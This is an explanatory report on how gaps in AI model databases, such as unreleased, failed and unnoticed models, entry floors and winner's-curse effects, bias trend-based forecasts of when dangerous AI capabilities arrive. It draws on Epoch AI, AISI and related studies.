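# How survivorship in AI model databases distorts forecasts of when dangerous capabilities arrive

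## How model databases are built and how forecasts use them

Researchers who forecast AI progress usually start from a list of past models (trained AI systems such as GPT-4). They plot some property of those models against time, fit a line, and extend it to the level they care about. If that level represents a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, the projected date can influence when governments write rules and how long defenders think they have to prepare.

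Model databases are incomplete because companies keep some models private, some failed training runs are never written up, and recent or obscure work can go unnoticed for months or years. A trend fitted to the models that are listed may therefore differ from the trend in everything that developers trained. This survivorship bias could make a forecast too early, too late or less certain than it looks. No published study appears to have measured the total effect on a forecast of a dangerous capability, so the evidence comes from studies of parts of the problem, which are hard to understand without knowing what the databases contain.

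### Epoch AI's database

The largest public list of AI models belongs to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in the field. It began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper in which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022 and estimated the training compute of each. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards.

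To qualify, a model generally had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art, and be notable in some further way, for instance by having over 1,000 citations. The researchers picked models from 2020 onward by judgement, because these were too recent to have collected many citations. They also counted only the final training run of each model. Developers often train a system several times to choose its settings, but papers rarely report the earlier runs.

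Epoch AI has since widened the database well beyond milestones. The current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, set a low bar for entry: reliable documentation that the model exists and matters to machine learning, a learning component, and actual training (a purely theoretical design does not qualify). Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- over 5,000 citations (earlier versions of the rules required 1,000);
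- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark, meaning a standard test with enough citations, enough competing entries or a peer-reviewed publication behind it;
- comparable historical significance;
- equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

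The rules include worked examples of which models count as notable. A 1950s machine called the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator qualifies on historical grounds, although it has no paper of its own. A study of how performance scales in board games does not, because its models were small, few people cited it, and its author was not trying to set a record. When a developer trains one model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute. These choices tilt the notable subset towards large, expensive and successful models, which is reasonable for a history of the field but a problem when the subset is used as a sample of it.

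Forecasters rarely use the whole database. They take one of four subsets defined in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). The counts below come from the late November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields.

| Subset | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All | Meets the entry rules | 3,731 |
| Notable | Meets at least one test of notability | 1,128 |
| Large-scale | Training compute of at least 10²³ FLOP, known or possible | 521 |
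| Frontier | Among the largest by training compute at release | 138 |

Epoch AI's overview defines the frontier as the top ten models by training compute, but its field guide uses the top five. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 records (38%) include a figure for training compute, so any trend in compute is based on a minority of the entries.

Even recorded figures can be rough. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of three of the truth, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of thirty. The September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth of training compute in notable models at 4.4 times a year since 2010. At that rate, a threefold error in one model's compute equals about nine months of growth. Errors in both directions partly cancel when forecasters fit a trend line to hundreds of models, but much less when they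 fit it to ten.

New entries are all models that somebody has announced. Staff find them through literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements, benchmarks and suggestions, and an automated web search looks for new releases every week. The search is more thorough for the largest models. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it checked the recent releases of every developer known to have enough hardware, then the top of the benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on the open repository Hugging Face.

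Coverage is uneven across time and subject. The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Of these, 1,801 were language models developed since 2018 and 536 were vision models from the same period, the part of the database that Epoch AI considers most thorough. For 2010 to 2018, there were 131 language models and 152 vision models. Only 215 models date from before 2010, and most of those came from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. Coverage is probably thinner throughout for audio generation and other specialised fields. This gap matters especially for dangerous capabilities, because a specialised model, for example in biology, could be worrying long before it was widely known.

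Each record gives the date a model was published, announced or released, but not the date its training finished. Epoch AI's database includes some unreleased models, labeled as unavailable to the public, whose developers described them openly without offering access. It cannot include models that nobody outside the company has heard of.

### From a list of models to a date

To turn such a list into a forecast, a forecaster chooses which models to count, fits a line to some measure of those models over time, picks a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a model could contribute to serious harm), and finds the date when the line crosses it. If the line is *y = a + bt*, where *t* is time, it reaches a threshold *Y* at *t = (Y − a)/b*. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as compute, *y* is the logarithm of the quantity.

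Epoch AI's work on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) illustrates the first two steps and most of the fourth. The ECI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale of general ability. Epoch AI took the 13 "reasoning" models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that held the top score when they came out, from September 2024 to June 2026, and fitted a straight line to their scores. The line rises 14 points a year and, extended beyond the last of those models, reaches 165 points around 27 August 2026. Epoch AI also drew a band around the line that should contain the next leading model's score nine times in ten. The upper edge of the band reaches 165 at the end of April 2026 and the lower edge at the end of November. The forecast for this one level therefore spans seven months, even before accounting for missing models.

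The choice of models sets the slope. Fitted separately, the leading models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year.

The threshold in the third step, a score of 165, has no meaning by itself, so this example does not forecast danger. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, someone has to tie a score to something a model can do. One rough link is to the time horizon measured by METR, a research non-profit. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with about a doubling of the time horizon.

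The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking tasks, which are closer to the capability that governments fear. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI fitted an exponential curve to the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024.

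The revision makes a large difference to forecast dates. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour working day takes a factor of 30, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at 8 months per doubling and 23 months at 4.7. When AISI left out any single model, the 4.7-month estimate moved to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would shift the date by three months or less. That is reassuring about the models AISI had, but it cannot show what the curve would look like with models AISI never saw. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon performed well above what either estimate predicted. Epoch AI's trend data includes GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. AISI cautions that its results do not show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

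Forecasts of compute rest on Epoch AI's database more directly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many notable models will pass thresholds like the 10²⁵ FLOP that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". The forecasters first projected the largest training run of each future year from trends in spending, hardware and the length of runs. They then assumed that the compute of other notable models would be distributed below the largest run much as it had been since 2010, adjusted for how many developers compete near the top. Finally, they projected the number of notable models each year, drew that many from the distribution, and counted how many exceeded each threshold. The median scenario has 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and 235 by 2030. The two more extreme scenarios have 61 and 528 by 2030.

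According to the same report, at least 324 known models were probably above 10²³ FLOP at the time. Of these, 156 counted as notable, and only 84 were notable and also had a compute estimate, so the trend rested on about a quarter of the models known to be that large. Epoch AI therefore describes its forecast as one of models that "would hypothetically be included in the Notable Models dataset" after release. It expects few of the largest models to be missing, because the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That assumption is important because the largest models are also the most likely to be dangerous.

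### Names for the gaps

Model databases miss three kinds of model. Unreleased models are trained systems that the public cannot use, and they matter here only if their developers have said nothing about them. Failed models come from runs that a developer abandoned or that worked too badly to announce. Models not yet noticed are public but have not attracted the citations, users or attention that would get them into a database or marked as notable.

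The broadest term for the resulting problem is *selection bias*, an error that arises because the chance of a case being in the data depends on the thing under study. Measurements of compute growth in notable models have this problem, because an expensive model counts as notable on the day it appears, while a cheap one may have to wait for citations. *Survivorship bias* is the special case in which only cases that passed some test remain. The 2022 study's rule of counting final training runs is an example, because it leaves out the compute used in runs that a developer tried and discarded.

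It also matters whether anyone knows that a case is missing. Under *truncation*, cases outside some limit are absent, and nobody can tell from the data how many there were. The ECI omits any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and the list of 264 scored models doesn't show how many were left out. Under *censoring*, the case is in the data, but its value is known only to lie beyond some limit. AISI's longest hacking task would take an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so its true horizon could be far longer than the suite can measure. Censoring is easier to correct because the forecaster knows which cases it affects.

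*Reporting delay* is the time between a model's existence or release and its entry in a database. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The newest part of any trend is therefore the least complete. For example, the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, and Epoch AI thinks most of the fall comes from gaps in coverage.

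### Four meanings of "arrival"

A forecast of when a capability will arrive can refer to four different dates, and the gaps do not affect them equally.

The earliest milestone is first existence, when at least one model has the capability, even if only its developer has access. Omitting undisclosed models causes the largest errors here, because a trend line fitted to public models puts first existence too late by however long the developer had the capability before the public did. On the ECI's recent trend, scores rise by about one point every 26 days, so if a developer's best internal model were 5 points ahead of the best public one (an invented figure), the estimate would be a little over four months late.

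First measurement happens when someone tests for the capability and finds it. The delay depends on who has access to the model and how hard the tests are. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview before its deployment, then received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Dating that ability by the model's name alone would therefore give the wrong date.

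The dates in Epoch AI's records are closest to the date of first public access, although a model can be announced before the public can use it. A trend line fitted to released models forecasts this date, whatever its author calls it. Undisclosed models barely affect the forecast as long as companies keep holding models back for about the same length of time. If companies start holding them back for longer, the forecast will be too early.

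The first open-weight release usually comes last. At that point, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it out of sight. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Models not yet noticed matter more here, because a small specialised system that anyone can download might cross a threshold without ever appearing on a list of notable models.

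Leaving out failed runs biases all four dates in the opposite direction. A forecaster who knows how much developers plan to spend but sees only the runs that worked will overestimate how reliably spending produces capability, and so will predict every date too early.

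## What theory and simulation say about the size and direction of the error

Missing models can shift a trend line up or down or change its slope. A shift makes the forecast date wrong by the same amount of time at every threshold, while the error from a changed slope grows the further away the threshold is. A few invented numbers illustrate how large either error can get.

### Constant and growing gaps

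Suppose the best public model follows the line *y = a + bt*, and developers always have an unreleased model that is *g* points better. The internal line is then *y = a + g + bt*. It has the same slope and crosses every threshold earlier, by

*date error = g/b*.

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the best public score on the ECI at 174. At 14 points a year, public models would reach a threshold of 180 in 6/14 of a year, or 5.1 months. If developers are three months ahead internally, their best model already scores 177.5, and they would reach 180 in only 2.1 months. A forecaster who uses the 5.1-month figure to predict when such a model will first exist is three months late, and the error would be the same for a threshold of 250. On a slower trend, the same number of points takes longer to gain. At 6 points a year, the rate for older, non-reasoning models, a 3.5-point gap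 is seven months.

The choice of starting point can shift a forecast by more than three months. The line that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026, about five points below the actual record. Starting from the line puts the public crossing of 180 about 9.6 months away, four and a half months later than starting from the record. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the record may be partly due to luck and the line may be out of date.

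The formula also works for training compute, on a logarithmic scale. If developers always used as much compute on discarded runs as on reported ones, true compute would be double the recorded figure. With compute growing by a factor of 4.4 a year, the recorded trend would trail the true one by log 2/log 4.4 of a year, or 5.6 months. This error disappears if the threshold is also estimated from recorded compute. A forecaster who estimates that a capability takes 10²⁷ recorded FLOP, and then extends the trend in recorded FLOP, gets the right date.

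A gap that widens does more harm, because it changes the slope. Let *L(t)* be the internal–public lag for a capability that first exists at time *t*, so that the public gets it at *t + L(t)*. If *I* is the best internal score and *P* the best public one, then *I(t) = P(t + L(t))*, and differentiating gives

*I′(t) = P′(t + L(t)) × (1 + L′(t))*.

Suppose the lag grows from two months to six over a year. Then *L′* is 4/12, and internal progress is a third faster than public progress, at 18.7 ECI points a year instead of 14. In those twelve months, the developer's internal models advance as far as public releases do in sixteen months.

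Outsiders have to be careful with this formula, because they usually know when a model was released but not when it was created. Suppose a model released one January had a lag of two months, and a model released the next January had a lag of six. The two were created eight months apart, so internal progress was 50% faster than public progress. Dividing the four-month increase in lag by the twelve months between releases would wrongly give a third.

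A growing lag matters more when the threshold is farther away. At 14 points a year, the public line takes two years to rise from 174 to 202. A developer reaches 202 in 22 months if the lag stays at two months, and in 16.5 months if it starts at two months and grows by four months a year. For the nearer threshold of 180, the developer arrives less than a month earlier with the growing lag than with the constant one.

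The published error bars do not cover this error, because they describe uncertainty only about the models in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, estimates that the public frontier rises 0.55 units a year on its original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and extends that trend three years ahead. Within that interval, the level forecast for the end of the three years could arrive about six months earlier or eight months later. If the lag between the internal and public frontiers grew by four months a year, the internal frontier would rise 0.73 units a year, which is above the top of the interval.

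Forecasters also cannot tell from public scores whether the technology has slowed or companies have started holding models back for longer. If internal progress stayed at 14 points a year while the lag grew from two months to six, public progress would drop to 10.5 points a year. A forecaster would see a slowdown and predict later dates, just as the gap between the public and internal frontiers was growing. A shrinking lag has the opposite effect, but only temporarily, because a lag cannot fall below zero.

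### Entry floors

Many inclusion rules set a minimum score, amount of compute or number of citations. If the minimum stays fixed while the field improves, the trend among listed models is flatter than the true trend. In the early years only unusually strong models qualify, so the average for listed models starts far above the average for all models. The gap shrinks as ordinary models improve enough to qualify.

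If scores in a given year follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, and the list admits only scores above *F*, the average listed score is

*m + σλ(z)*, where *z = (F − m)/σ* and *λ(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))*.

*φ(z)* is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *1 − Φ(z)* is the share of models that score above the floor. In the table below, the true average rises 10 points a year and the standard deviation is 10.

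| Year | True average | Listed average, floor fixed at 120 | Listed average, floor always 10 above the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 125.3 | 125.3 |
| 1 | 120 | 128.0 | 135.3 |
| 2 | 130 | 132.9 | 145.3 |
| 3 | 140 | 140.6 | 155.3 |

A straight line through the fixed-floor column rises 5.1 points a year, about half the true rate. If extended, the line reaches an average score of 160 in year 7, while the true average reaches it in year 5. The column's yearly gain also grows from 2.7 points in the first year to 7.7 in the third, which could easily be mistaken for a speed-up in AI even though true progress is steady.

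The moving floor adds the same 15.3 points each year and doesn't change the slope, because *z* is constant. This holds only if the spread of scores stays the same. If the floor stayed one standard deviation above the average while that standard deviation grew by a point a year, the listed trend would be 1.5 points a year too steep.

Epoch AI's inclusion rules contain both fixed and moving floors. The thresholds of 5,000 citations, one million users and 10²³ FLOP are fixed, while the cutoff for the frontier subset moves with the field. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher, so it was fixed until a model cost $100 million and has moved since. Fixed floors distort the oldest data most, so a forecaster who fits only recent years avoids much of the error. They also don't bias a trend line fitted to record-holding models, as long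 as the record was above the floor throughout the period.

### The best of a growing field

Trend lines through record-holders, like the ECI's, have a different weakness, because the record depends on the number of models. If model scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 10 would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2 above. The record would therefore rise as the number of models grew, even if the average model never improved. With a standard deviation of 5 points, going from 10 models to 100 would add 4.8 points, about four months of progress at the current ECI rate.

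Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds less than the one before, and a field that stops growing adds nothing. A line fitted while the number of models is growing rapidly will therefore predict that dangerous capabilities arrive earlier than they do.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how widely real models vary, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, developer and release period. After allowing for all three, large developers' models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that spread is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation is a factor of 4.3. Going from the best of 10 models to the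 best of 100 would then be worth a factor of four in compute, or nearly a year of growth in training compute.

That probably overstates the effect at the frontier, where few developers can afford to compete. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance there. GPT-4.5, the top scorer in their final period, was relatively inefficient by OpenAI's standards and scored highest because of its size.

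The number of competitors matters much more for estimates of the least compute needed to reach a given capability. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the period. When Mertens and colleagues added small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Small developers also specialise in small models, so the larger number of developers doesn't explain all of the difference. But a forecaster who asks when a group with little money could train a dangerous model would get very different answers depending on whether the data include small developers.

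The same arithmetic shows that the size of the error depends on which models are missing. If a list of 100 models loses 90 at random, its expected best score falls by 0.97 standard deviations. If it loses only the best model, the expected best score falls by 0.36 standard deviations, more than a third as much. A database that covers 99% of models can therefore still lack the one that matters most for forecasting when a capability first exists.

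More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose a forecaster records the best public score every day. That score is on average three months old if a record-setting release comes every six months, but only two weeks old if one comes every month. Switching from the first schedule to the second adds 2.9 ECI points to the daily average without any change in the technology. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this in one version of its analysis by drawing a straight line between successive records. Its main finding, that progress sped up with reasoning models, held either way.

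Finally, record-holders tend to be lucky in their test scores, an effect usually called the *winner's curse*. The top scorer among several noisy measurements is probably not quite as good as it looks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this in automated systems that generate many candidates and keep the best scorer. After 19 rounds, the improvement measured on the selection test was too high by 10.8 points when that test had 16 questions, and by 1.8 points when it had 256.

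ECI scores are noisy too. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about three points either side, so the standard deviation is about two. If ten equally good models were scored with this much noise, the highest score would be about three points too high, and a forecast starting from it would be two to three months too early. The actual error is probably smaller, because the top models are not equally good and errors in shared benchmarks affect them all.

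### When compute depends on the quality of the algorithms

A database of every model ever trained would remove the errors due to hidden models and entry floors, but not those due to lucky test scores or a growing field. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another error that would remain, which comes from how developers choose the size of the models they train.

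Whitfill's example is an influential estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters need this number because developers improve models both by spending more and by using better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They used a scaling law, a formula that links a model's loss (its average error when predicting text) to its number of parameters *N* and amount of training data *D*. They then let both become more productive over time:

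*L = E + A·N^(−α)·e^(−hT) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−kT)*.

*T* is the number of years since a starting date, *E* is the loss that no model can eliminate, and *h* and *k* represent improvements in methods. The productivity of data grows at the rate *k/β*. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.036 and *β* at 0.040, so this rate is 0.9 a year on a logarithmic scale. After adding a small gain in the productivity of parameters, they concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

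The formula gives every developer in a given year equally good methods. Whitfill finds that hard to believe and adds a term, *ε*, for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year. Leaving parameters and *E* aside for simplicity, the true relationship becomes

*ln L = ln B − β ln D − kT − βε*.

The regression leaves out *ε* because nobody records it. This omission matters only if *ε* is related to *D*. The quality of developers' methods probably does influence how much data and compute they use, because they test those methods in small experiments before committing to a large run.

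Whitfill's theorem gives the direction of the resulting error:

*sign of the bias in k/β = − sign of Cov(ln D, ε)*.

The regression understates algorithmic progress if developers with better methods use more data, and overstates it if they use less. The theorem assumes that datasets have grown over time, that more data helps, that algorithms have improved, and that any negative covariance is not too large.

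If the best developers also have the largest datasets, their models do well for both reasons. A regression that includes dataset size but not developer skill attributes the whole advantage to data, so its estimate of *β* is too high. Since datasets have grown over the years, the regression also attributes too much of the improvement over time to data and too little to better methods, which makes its estimate of *k* too low. Both errors lower the estimate of *k/β*.

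The size of the error follows from Whitfill's proof. Write *r* for the true rate *k/β*, *s* for the yearly growth of *ln D*, *c* for its covariance with *ε*, and *v* for the variance of *ln D* around its trend. Then

*bias = −(r + s) × c/(v + c)*.

When *r* = 0.45, *s* = 0.95 and *c* is a quarter of *v*, the estimate is 0.17. If *c* is the same size but negative, the estimate is 0.92. Negative covariance distorts the estimate more because it shrinks the denominator.

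Whitfill also ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and publication years in Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year, about half the published estimate, and drew the hidden quality term at random 1,000 times for each level of correlation with dataset size. At a correlation of +0.5, the estimated rate from the regression was 16.5% a year. At −0.5 it was 93%, close to the published estimate.

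Those errors would change a forecast of when a developer could match today's models with a tenth of the data. The true rate gives about five years, while the two biased estimates give 14 years and two and a half years. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much hidden quality varies, which he had to guess.

He does not claim to know the sign either. Companies with good data engineering may also have good algorithms, which would make the correlation positive. But a company with better algorithms may be able to win with a modest training run and see no reason to pay for a larger one, which would make it negative. The data from Mertens and colleagues slightly favor a negative correlation, since developers that train larger models seem to use compute less efficiently, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. They do confirm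 that the hidden term is large, with some developers up to 61 times as efficient as others.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that progress is overstated. Controlled experiments that vary the data while holding algorithms fixed give a *β* of about 0.37, nine times the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Since *β* is in the denominator of *k/β*, their estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. He calls this a first pass and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that it might arise because about 80% of their models with known compute fell in a range where a high and a low exponent fit almost equally well.

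Selection probably cannot explain the whole factor of nine, even in Whitfill's simplified model. Lowering *β* from 0.37 to 0.04 would require *c* to be −0.89*v*, and that covariance would also add 0.33*s* to the estimate of *k*. Since that estimate is only 0.036, the true *k* would be positive only if *s* were below 0.11, meaning datasets grew by less than about 11% a year. An *s* near 0.95 fits the simulation's results much better.

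Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho agreed that it is "clearly false" that all developers have equally good software, and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but it had little effect on the numbers. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

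Ho's best guess nevertheless rose to about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That figure includes post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful product), which the 2024 study left out. Ho's main argument is that several methods all point to rapid progress. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because all the pre-training estimates in the comparison come from observing existing models. If developers choose compute based on their algorithms, those estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

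Experiments avoid the problem, because the researcher decides which algorithm gets how much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods this way and found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain. The gain was far larger at the scale of 2023's models, and 72% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer. According to Epoch AI, the results imply a 2.2-fold gain each year at 10²³ FLOP.

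That is below the observational estimate of about threefold, but well above the 12% a year that a ninefold overstatement would imply. The comparison is rough because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and anything beyond that is extrapolated. Ho and Whitfill have since jointly argued for more work of this kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

Scale dependence is itself a problem for forecasters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume capability equals *A × T*, where *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is compute, and calculate *A* as whatever *T* cannot explain. In an extreme alternative, capability equals *min(A, T) × T*, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the algorithms became.

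The bias Whitfill describes may matter less for an ordinary forecast than its size suggests. In his formulas, the errors in *β* and *k* cancel exactly as long as data keeps growing at its historical rate. The regression misestimates how much data and algorithms each contribute, but gets their combined contribution right. The errors no longer cancel when a forecast involves data that departs from that trend, as in forecasts of what happens if governments cap training compute, or of when a small group could reproduce a capability cheaply.

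Whitfill's bias is distinct from the bias due to missing models, but missing models can produce the same correlation. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of model, with small or large datasets and poor or good algorithms, so dataset size and algorithm quality are uncorrelated. If a database omits the models with both small datasets and poor algorithms because they perform too badly for anyone to notice, the correlation among the remaining three kinds is −0.5. This is the same value at which Whitfill's simulation turned 45% into 93%.

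A floor on performance would do this, but a floor on compute alone would not. The data of Ho and colleagues have a mild performance floor, because when a paper reported ten or more models, they prioritized those with the best scores.

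## Re-analyses of the same data under different inclusion rules

Researchers can check for some of these errors by changing which models they include and refitting the trend. They have done this for training compute, training costs and the number of large models. The effect of model selection is harder to isolate in METR's time horizons, because METR has changed its set of models and its tasks at the same time.

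### Training compute

Sevilla and colleagues applied two filters in their 2022 study. They first chose 123 milestone systems, then removed those that used very little compute for their time, dropping any model whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within 18 months of it. The study reports five dropped models in its text but shows seven in its chart. Many came from unusual fields such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek.

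The study does not report a doubling time with these models included. Excluding them probably had little effect on it, because the Hanabi and hide-and-seek work dates from 2019, close to the middle of the post-2010 data, where a few low points lower a fitted line without changing its slope much.

The other filter separated "large-scale" models, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, from the rest. Sevilla and colleagues first picked these by eye, then found that a cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations above the average for the time roughly reproduced their choice. They also tried lower cutoffs on the models from 2016 to 2022.

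| Cutoff (standard deviations above average) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | Other models | Their doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 63 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 57 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 51 | 6.7 months |

Moving the cutoff changes little. A hundredfold increase in the compute of large-scale models takes 68 months in the top row and 77 in the bottom one, while the 95% interval for the doubling time in the top row alone runs from 7.6 to 21.9 months. Using the trend for the other models makes a much bigger difference, because their compute grows a hundredfold in 40 months.

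The choice of period also affects the estimate. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Sevilla and colleagues had 31 models for nearly the same period and got 3.7 months, so doubling the sample hardly changed the result. For December 2017 to early 2022 they got 4.5 months. A single line through both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either period alone, because the later line starts about 20 times lower than the earlier one ends. AlphaGo and its successors had raised the end of the earlier line, and most of the models that followed were much smaller.

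Trends fitted to record-setting models are even more sensitive to which models are included. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the data, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022 according to the study's table, or about every year according to its text. Without them, it doubled every 7.5 months. Removing them also raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to beat them. Because of this sensitivity, Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to records.

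They also considered how a much longer list would affect the trend. Adding obscure papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a longer list would probably make growth before 2010 look slightly slower. It would make average growth in recent years look faster, because the compute used by smaller models was growing faster than the compute used by the largest ones.

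Epoch AI has since run something close to this experiment, expanding its list of notable models from 123 to 796 by 2024. In September 2025 it estimated that training compute had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which is a doubling every 5.6 months. The 2022 study found the same doubling time for 2010 to 2022. This is good evidence that the growth rate doesn't depend much on which published models are listed. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the new entries had to pass similar tests of notability.

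### Training costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested the definition of the frontier in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. From the 276 notable models released between October 2015 and December 2023 that had compute estimates, they kept the 41 that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The cost of the final training run, including energy and hardware depreciation, grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

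Taking the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10 gave similar growth rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent checks would be, because every model in the top 3 is also in the top 5, 10 and 20. Cottier and colleagues also compared three other ways to define the frontier. Only one gave a clearly different result. Keeping the 20% of models furthest above the overall compute trend produced a flatter line.

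A rule like that admits only models that are at least a fixed distance above the trend. Many early frontier models missed this threshold, and those that met it were unusually large for their time. This made the early end of the cost line too high, so growth looked slower. The top-ten rule has no such threshold. It also depends less on how thoroughly Epoch AI covers small models. If the database gained 100 of them, a top-20% rule would admit 20 more models, but the top ten would stay the same.

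Leaving out models trained on Google's TPU chips had a larger effect than most of these changes. Google does not sell the chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost. With those models excluded, 22 remained, and the estimated growth in training costs rose from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, costs would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027 at the lower rate and about nine months sooner at the higher one. The data could not show whether the TPU estimates were wrong or Google's costs really grew more slowly, because leaving out the chips also left out Google's models.

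### The number of large models

Missing models affect a count more directly than a growth rate. If a database always misses half of all models, the growth rate can still be right, but the count will be half what it should be.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed governments' compute thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because the database ran several months behind releases. By the end of 2028 they expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148).

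Kumar and Manning regard these medians as closer to lower bounds, because the forecast extrapolates from a list that omits some models. They expect the shortfall to be small near the frontier. The largest model of 2023, Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and any model above 10²⁵ FLOP that year probably cost enough or performed well enough to count as notable. A model that used 10²² FLOP, 1/5,000 of Gemini Ultra's compute, could easily meet none of the criteria for notability. Even at 10²³ FLOP, fewer than half of the known models counted as notable in Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

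The forecast has a setting that can partly correct for this. Kumar and Manning assume that the share of training compute spent on models no larger than *m* is

*(m/M)^k*,

where *M* is the size of the largest model that year. In the data, *k* is close to 1. A smaller *k* shifts compute towards small models, and so raises their number.

| Size relative to the largest model | Share of compute, *k* = 1 | Share of compute, *k* = 0.5 |
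|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1 | 90% | 68% |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | 9% | 22% |
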